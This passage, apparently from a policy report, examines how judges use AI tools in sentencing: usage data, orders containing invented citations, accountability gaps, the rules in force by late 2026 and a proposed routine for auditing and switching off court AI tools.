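JudgeGPT kept records of what judges typed, which are better evidence of their habits than a survey. The researchers used an LLM to sort the conversations by task. These are the average shares for the 805 judges in the analysis:

| What the judge asked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| An explanation of a general legal point | 40% |
| Improvements to text the judge had written | 17% |
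| New text, such as an order | 15% |
| Statutes or past cases | 12% |
| The right ruling in a particular case | 8% |
| A summary of a document, or answers about it | 4% |

In one conversation from the 8%, a judge described a smuggling case and asked whether the accused was entitled to bail. In another, the judge set out a dispute between two brothers over a business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" A minority of judges accounted for most of these requests. For the median judge, they made up less than 1% of conversations.

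About a fifth of prompts fell into a broader category that includes requests to supply the reasoning or write a whole order from the bare facts. In another fifth, the judge had already decided and wanted help only with the wording. Targeted training led judges to use the assistant more for editing and summaries and less for open legal questions, which they had been warned were especially likely to produce invented answers.

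A judge who asks the assistant for a ruling may not follow it. The judge may want a second opinion, or the other side's best argument. The researchers did not compare the assistant's answers with the judges' rulings, so nobody knows how often judges followed its suggestions.

### How American judges use these tools

Jaitley and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 16%. Only 2% used AI to draft documents filed in cases.

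The figures for all federal judges overstate the use of AI in sentencing. More than a quarter of those who replied were bankruptcy judges, who do not sentence anyone. Of the 43 district judges, who sentence people for felonies, 47% had never used any of the listed tools at work and 14% used one at least weekly. Judges with strong views about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

Two of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks said they used AI to "make decisions", and five said they used it to "inform decisions". Judges may be reluctant to admit this, or may not think of their use in those terms. Fifteen judges reported using particular AI tools and then said they did not use AI in their work. Some judges also did not know whether their staff used it.

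Judges' rules for their staff vary widely. A third of judges permit AI, a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. One judge who permits it for research wrote that "we specifically do not allow AI to reason or write for us". Another treats citing an invented case as grounds for dismissal. Another let clerks try an AI research product, then banned such tools for casework because the team decided the risks outweighed the benefits. Most judges said that their court administration had not offered training or that they weren't sure whether it had. In Pakistan, training led judges to use AI regularly rather than occasionally. The US federal judiciary set up a task force in 2025 to consider whether it needs new policies (Thomsen, 2026, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*).

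More enthusiastic users describe a wider range of tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) lists jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. Researching this way is quick, but the lawyers need to hear what he found so they can respond.

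The National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, helped interview 13 judges in ten states who had adopted AI early. Its *Judicial use of generative AI* reports that each judge used it differently, but all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several compared the tool to an intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew. This is a good safety rule, since a judge who knows roughly what to expect will notice a strange answer. But it also limits the benefit, because judges most need help with unfamiliar law.

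### When invented law reaches a court order

Lawyers have embarrassed themselves with invented citations since 2023. In 2025 the same errors turned up in orders that courts had issued.

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misreported case outcomes. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October 2025. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and a clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both chambers issued the drafts before doing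 the usual checks. Neals then put his policy in writing. Wingate began requiring a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of cited cases.

In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the trial judge signed an order, prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals suspected that AI had invented them. It threw out the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500.

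These three orders show that a policy against AI is not enough if nobody checks the draft, but they cannot show how common the problem is, and none of them was a sentence. The errors came to light because someone on the losing side read the order closely, which may happen less often in sentencing. Judges give many of their reasons aloud, most federal districts keep the written statement of reasons under seal, and an overworked defence lawyer has little time to look up every case. An invented fact about the defendant is even harder to catch than an invented case, because there is no database to check it against.

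### Whether a judge must write the reasons

Some lawyers think even a flawless AI draft would be improper. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira's argument that giving reasons is part of what makes a decision a court's decision, as well as a way to let others check it. In his view, a court may bind people only if a human judge has written reasons for that particular case and can defend them. He argues that a statistical system cannot supply such reasons, however accurate it is on average, because it produces text from patterns in other text. He would let AI support a decision as long as reasoning written by a human remains its legal basis.

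Many judges already do not write their own reasons. Law clerks often produce the first draft, and judges sometimes sign orders that one side's lawyer has prepared. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court criticised trial judges for copying the winning side's proposed findings word for word, but held that the findings were still the court's own. It is hard to see why a judge who can adopt a lawyer's draft could never adopt one written by AI.

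The reply rebuts the claim that the judge must choose every word. But a clerk differs from an LLM in important ways. A good clerk has read the file, discussed the case with the judge and can say, "I couldn't make this paragraph work." Judges also sometimes change their minds because their reasons don't make a coherent argument when written down. An LLM can remove that test because, if asked to justify 70 months for the bank robber and then 87, it will probably write a persuasive page for each. A judge who sees only one of those pages may take its fluency as a sign that her decision was sound.

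An appeal court could not detect this, because it reviews the written reasons and cannot tell whether they came before or after the decision. It therefore matters more whether the judge decides first than who writes the text. An assistant that turns her notes into clear prose has not done her job for her if she has already decided the sentence and noted why. But if she gives it the file and asks for an order, the assistant has supplied the reasons, even if she agrees with all of them. The JudgeGPT records suggest that judges did each of these about equally often.

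### One sentencing file

The federal bank robbery with the toy gun and the under-age driver shows how a judge could divide the work. Suppose the file contains the pre-sentence report, the lawyers' objections, a statement from the cashier and six letters, one of them from the driver's mother.

| Step | What the judge may delegate | What she must do herself |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the facts | A timeline with page references | Read the pre-sentence report, objections, statement and letters |
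| Calculate the range | A check of the arithmetic | Rule on every disputed fact |
| Research the toy gun | A search for relevant cases | Read each case she relies on |
| Hold the hearing | A transcript and a list of unanswered questions | Listen to the defendant and respond to what he says |
| Choose the sentence | Nothing | Decide the length and note her reasons |
| Write the reasons | Editing her notes | Check every fact and citation in the final text |

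Before anyone uploads a case file, the court needs an AI system that keeps it private. A pre-sentence report may describe someone's mental illness or a relative's crimes, so staff should not paste it into a public chatbot.

The judge reads the file before she opens the timeline. In the fourth letter, the driver's mother writes that the robbery was her son's idea and that he talked the man into it. A summary might reduce all six letters to "family and friends ask for leniency". But a judge who believes the mother may decide that the man did not direct the driver and remove the two levels added for that. That would lower the range under the 2026 guidelines from 70–87 months to 57–71. After reading the file, she can use the timeline to find pages quickly. As a further check, she can ask the assistant to list places where the letters contradict the report.

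For the calculation, an ordinary calculator that uses the current rules is safer than an AI model that may have learned the old loss threshold.

Suppose the case would take her five hours without AI: two to read the file, one for research, one for the hearing and one to write the reasons. If AI halves the time she spends on research and writing, including checking its work, she saves an hour. Reading a 15-minute summary instead of the file would save another hour and three quarters, but she would probably never learn what the mother wrote.

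At the hearing, the man apologises to the cashier and says he has paid back the driver's legal fees. The judge decides on a sentence, writes down four reasons and asks the assistant to turn them into a page of plain English. The assistant adds a claim that the man "has shown little remorse", which the judge deletes.

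## Assigning responsibility and overseeing the system in use

If the judge had overlooked the assistant's invented claim that the robber "has shown little remorse", it would have become part of the official reasons for his sentence, and she would have been responsible because she signed them. But a court administrator chose the assistant and a company built it, and both were better able than she was to stop it from making similar claims about other defendants. Before anything goes wrong, a court should set up a way to hold each of them to account.

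### Who answers for a bad sentence

| Who | What they control | Main check on them | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The sentence | Appeal | The record may not show what the system changed |
| Probation service | The facts entered and the report | Objections before sentencing; outside inspection | One defendant rarely sees a fault that affects everyone |
| Court administration | Which tool to use and when to stop | Audits and public reports | It may be auditing its own choice |
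| Developer | The design and updates | Contract; lawsuits | The contract may give no access, and the law may give no claim |

An appeal court can correct a miscalculated guideline range by redoing the calculation, but it cannot check how a risk score affected a judge's thinking. The judge in *Loomis* said the score had made no difference, and nobody could verify this. In the Malaysian case of *Denis*, the appeal court reduced the sentence without explanation, so we cannot tell whether the tool's recommendation influenced the appeal as well. Recording a provisional sentence before the judge sees the score would help, but only if the system has not already affected the case. In Shanghai, however, prosecutors may show a defendant the predicted sentence during plea negotiations, long before a judge decides.

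Appeals deal with one person at a time. Suppose a faulty tool adds two months to the average sentence, and sentences in similar cases have a standard deviation of 18 months. No single defendant could prove that the tool had lengthened his sentence. An auditor comparing sentences given with and without the tool would need about 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

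Lawsuits do little to fill this gap. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial decisions, even malicious ones, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). The immunity exists so that judges can decide cases without worrying about who might sue them. Many courts give similar protection to probation officers who write pre-sentence reports.

Developers have no such immunity, but suing them is hard too. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the PSA pretrial checklist after a man released days earlier allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the checklist was not a "product" under New Jersey's liability law because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially. The second reason would not protect a company that sells its tool. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December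 2026, cover software, but they provide compensation only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for extra months in prison.

A contract can give the court more than the law does, including a right to inspect the software and a promise that the company will pay for harm its defects cause. But because that promise protects the court rather than the defendant, the company may never have to pay if the defendant cannot sue the court.

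Outside inspectors can find problems that appeals and lawsuits miss, though they may find them late. The Dutch inspectorate examined OxRec itself, so no defendant had to prove that the tool had changed his sentence. But the inspectorate acted about six years after a law professor had warned of the problem.

### The rules in late 2026

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) contain the most detailed rules written specifically for courts. The table compares them with the EU's AI Act, three American state rules and two sets of international guidance.

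| Rule | What it forbids | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits | For high-risk systems, documentation, logs, human oversight and an assessment of effects on rights | National authorities |
| Virginia statute (2025) | Sentencing without a human decision-maker | That AI recommendations remain open to legal objection | Courts, case by case |
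| Idaho statute (2019) | Trade-secret claims that keep a defendant from examining a pretrial tool | Public access to the records used to build and validate it | Courts, case by case |
| California court rule (2025) | Putting confidential information into public generative AI systems | A written policy in any court that allows generative AI | Each court |
| India's draft (2026) | Risk scores; opaque systems that affect liberty; decisions by AI alone | Approval, impact assessment, a register and yearly audits | Committees of judges |
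| Council of Europe charter (2018) | Nothing binding | Principles, including that users stay in control | Nobody |
| UNESCO guidelines for courts (2025) | Nothing binding | Principles, including human oversight and auditability | Nobody |

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. This covers sentence predictors and many research assistants, but not purely administrative software. Tools that help the authorities assess someone's risk of reoffending are also high-risk. FAIR-PReSONS's *Socio-technical AI and the Reform of Recidivism Prediction* notes that the Act's ban on crime prediction exempts tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal behaviour. If a score is based largely on convictions and a judge weighs it with the rest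 of the file, it is therefore more likely to be high-risk than banned.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments made days earlier moved the date for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance. Systems already on the market may have longer. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments clarify which systems qualify for this extra time. The Act therefore gives a European defendant sentenced this winter little protection beyond its bans.

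One of the changes should make audits easier. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, if no other data will do and they follow strict safeguards. The Dutch inspectorate warned of possible discrimination by OxRec but did not measure it. The new rule gives a court or probation service a clearer legal basis for measuring it, but the amendment explicitly does not require anyone to look for bias.

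The national data protection authority will usually enforce the rules for courts. It can act against a faulty system but may not interfere with judges' decisions, so it cannot shorten a sentence. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that suppliers must still monitor their systems after sale.

**American states.** Virginia's statute leaves every sentencing decision to a human, but judges there already had final say and often ignored the state's risk tool. The law does not require anyone to test such tools. Idaho's statute is stronger because it opens the data behind a tool to public inspection and lets defendants see how their own scores were calculated. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, tells lawyers to know this law when they handle risk scores at bail, sentencing and supervision. The statute covers only pretrial tools, however, so a defendant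 could use it to examine his score at a bail hearing but not at sentencing. California's rule has a similar gap. It binds court staff, and judges in their administrative work, but judges have only an advisory standard when deciding cases.

Wisconsin's limits on COMPAS came from a court ruling, so enforcing them depends on appeals. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a RAND report for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, makes much broader recommendations, which no state has to follow. It recommends that courts disclose in their findings when AI informed a decision and give defence lawyers full access to the tool. It also advises agencies not to expand risk assessment until audits, human oversight and a way to correct errors are in place.

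India's draft rules ban AI risk scores for any purpose in court, including bail and predicting recidivism, and no authority may grant an exception. They treat any AI output about a sentence as advisory. They also forbid using AI for "dispute-outcome prediction", but it is unclear whether this covers a tool that predicts the usual sentence. The ban on scores protects defendants from bad formulas, but judges who consider whether an accused person will flee will still have to predict it unaided, and the New York bail study found that judges often do this poorly.

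The draft holds the officer who makes a decision with AI "exclusively" accountable for it, so a judge cannot blame a hallucination or an opaque system. This is less fair when an administrator has given her a faulty tool that she had no means of testing. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring contracts that let the court inspect a supplier's system and that divide liability between court and supplier.

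The yearly audits required by India's draft have an obvious weakness, because they must be done "in-house" and no outsider may take away the code or data to check them. Studies by the developers of risk tools tend to report better accuracy than independent ones, and a court that audits its own purchase has a similar reason to be lenient. Internal reviewers can still be frank if the law requires their audits to be published. The U.S. Department of Justice both runs and reviews PATTERN, yet it published figures showing that the tool overstated Black prisoners' risk. India's draft requires courts to publish a yearly summary of audit results, but not necessarily the full audits.

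The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft on 24 November. If the rules are adopted, each High Court's chief justice would choose when they take effect there. Some High Courts have set stricter rules of their own. Gujarat's policy keeps AI out of judgments but allows it for research and administration, according to *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026). Scroll.in's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making* reports that staff who break the policy may face disciplinary proceedings. The Punjab and Haryana High Court has told judges not to use tools such as ChatGPT even for legal research, News Arena India reports. Bans like these are hard to check, as the federal judge in New Jersey found when an intern used ChatGPT against his policy.

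**International guidance.** The Council of Europe's charter advises "the most extreme reservations" about using algorithms to profile individuals in criminal cases. The charter is advisory, as is the Council's 2024 recommendation on AI in prisons and probation. The Council's AI convention, opened for signature the same year, binds only countries that ratify it. UNESCO's guidelines can help a court write its own policy, but a defendant cannot enforce them.

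Rules about "AI" may also miss the tools that courts use most. The EU Act excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, and India's draft defines AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" predictions from data. A checklist score added up by a clerk may fall outside both definitions, even if the judge sees the same number an AI system would have produced. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) used a definition that excludes no system for being too simple. President Trump has since revoked the order behind that report, but a legislature could still adopt the definition. It would be simpler to regulate any score or recommendation a court uses, whatever produced it.

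### Whether a human decision is enough

Nearly all these rules rely on a human making the final decision, which people find reassuring. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* argues that using AI to decide cases can make proceedings seem less fair, and experiments support this. In one experiment that Innovation Origins describes, human judges scored 4.4 out of 7 for procedural fairness and AI judges slightly below 4. An AI procedure with a hearing and an understandable decision scored as well as a human procedure with neither.

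In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a human to an AI procedure closes the fairness gap. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's announcement of a seminar on the research, adds that the human's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief.

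Adding human review removed the fairness gap, even when the review was minimal. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn that this makes "human-washing" possible, in which a court makes a flawed system acceptable to the public by having someone glance at its output. Participants were judging described cases, and defendants facing prison may be harder to reassure. But the result is a good reason not to treat public confidence as evidence that a judge's review works.

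*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by University of Michigan researcher Ben Green, surveys 41 policies. They expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which Green argues people mostly cannot do. Green also argues that the policies do harm because they let agencies adopt flawed tools with a clear conscience and blame the person overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using the tool at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

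Some arithmetic shows how demanding that test is. Let e be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If 10% of outputs are wrong, she reduces errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to fix a bad output as to spoil a good one. Suppose she reviews 1,000 outputs, corrects 30 of the 100 bad ones and spoils 36 of the 900 good ones. The court ends up with 106 errors instead of 100.

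A court can measure how often judges catch factual errors in reports and how often they wrongly reject correct entries, but it can't measure either rate for judgments about the right length of a sentence. To test the judges on facts, it could give them practice files in which some reports contain a planted error, such as another person's conviction. If they catch few of these errors, the court should stop describing their review as a safeguard against them.

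However, Green's first claim is too strong for sentencing. Judges in Dane County made fewer mistakes than they would have by following the PSA's recommendations, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm. Requiring proof in advance could also keep out a tool that would improve on judges whose own predictions nobody has tested. A small trial is a sensible compromise because it produces evidence before the whole state depends on the tool.

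There are also good reasons, unrelated to catching errors, for a judge to decide the sentence. The robber can apologise to her and ask her to reconsider, and she can respond to facts that no form records. She has to weigh blame against public safety, which statistics cannot do for her, and an appeal court can make her explain the result. These reasons do not show that she can also inspect the software. That job needs other people who have access to many cases and the power to stop the system.

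### An oversight routine

The state court that chose the diversion tool described earlier could set up the following routine. Its numbers are examples.

Before the tool affects anyone, the court should publish its purpose, formula, supplier, version, test results and cost in a public register, and name an official responsible for the tool. Each update should get a new entry. The register should also list AI assistants that judges use for research or drafting, because defence lawyers cannot question a system they don't know about.

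**Purchase terms.** The court has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The contract should let independent auditors and defence experts examine the formula and run the software, and bar the company from citing trade secrets to refuse them. It should also forbid unannounced updates and require the company to keep old versions available for appeals. The court should own its data and be able to end the contract without penalty if the tool fails a test.

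An outside team revalidates the system each year by repeating the tests of accuracy, calibration and group differences on local cases. The main outcome takes three years to observe, so the team can use it only to test decisions that are at least three years old. It should add a one-year outcome to catch problems earlier. It should also check a random sample of files against the original court records. If it finds no errors in 300 files, the share of all files with errors is probably below 1%.

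Every six months, the court publishes how often judges refused diversion to people who qualified, broken down by race, sex and age. It should be careful with figures for individual judges. If judges refuse 40% of the time on average, a judge with 25 cases could refuse anywhere from about 20% to 60% by chance. The court could send each judge their own figures privately and publish figures only by courthouse. It should also check a very low refusal rate, which could mean that the tool is good or that nobody is reading the files.

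A defendant or his lawyer can report a suspected mistake on a one-page form, before or after sentencing, and the court answers within five working days. India's draft guarantees a hearing only to people harmed by a prohibited use of AI, but a permitted tool can also get someone's record wrong. When staff confirm a mistake, they should look for everyone else it affected. If the software has been counting dismissed charges as convictions, correcting one man's score could leave the same error in hundreds of others. Staff should recalculate every affected score and notify the lawyer for each defendant whose score changes.

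Officials who bought an AI tool will find reasons to keep it, so the court should set in advance the conditions for switching it off and give that decision to a panel that had no part in the purchase.

| What happens | What the court does |
|---|---|
| New violent convictions reach the limit set before launch | Suspends new diversions under the tool |
| The yearly test shows that the score means something clearly different for one group | Suspends the tool until the developer corrects and retests it |
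| More than 1% of sampled files contain an error that changes the result | Stops using scores until staff have checked the records |
| The supplier refuses an audit or changes the software without notice | Suspends the tool the same day |
| Nobody publishes the yearly test on time | The tool's authorisation expires |

The last condition matters most, because it turns the tool off if officials do nothing. Virginia had used its score for 17 years when Stevenson and Doleac reported that it predicted little better than guessing.

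Switching off a tool can also hurt people, because judges may send more low-risk people to prison without its recommendations for diversion. The court therefore needs a tested fallback, as India's draft also requires. The fallback here would be for judges to consider diversion for every eligible person using only the pre-sentence report. People already serving their sentences in the community would stay there unless they broke the conditions. If the tool's fault had wrongly kept anyone out of diversion, the court would notify the lawyers of those still in custody and hear their cases first.
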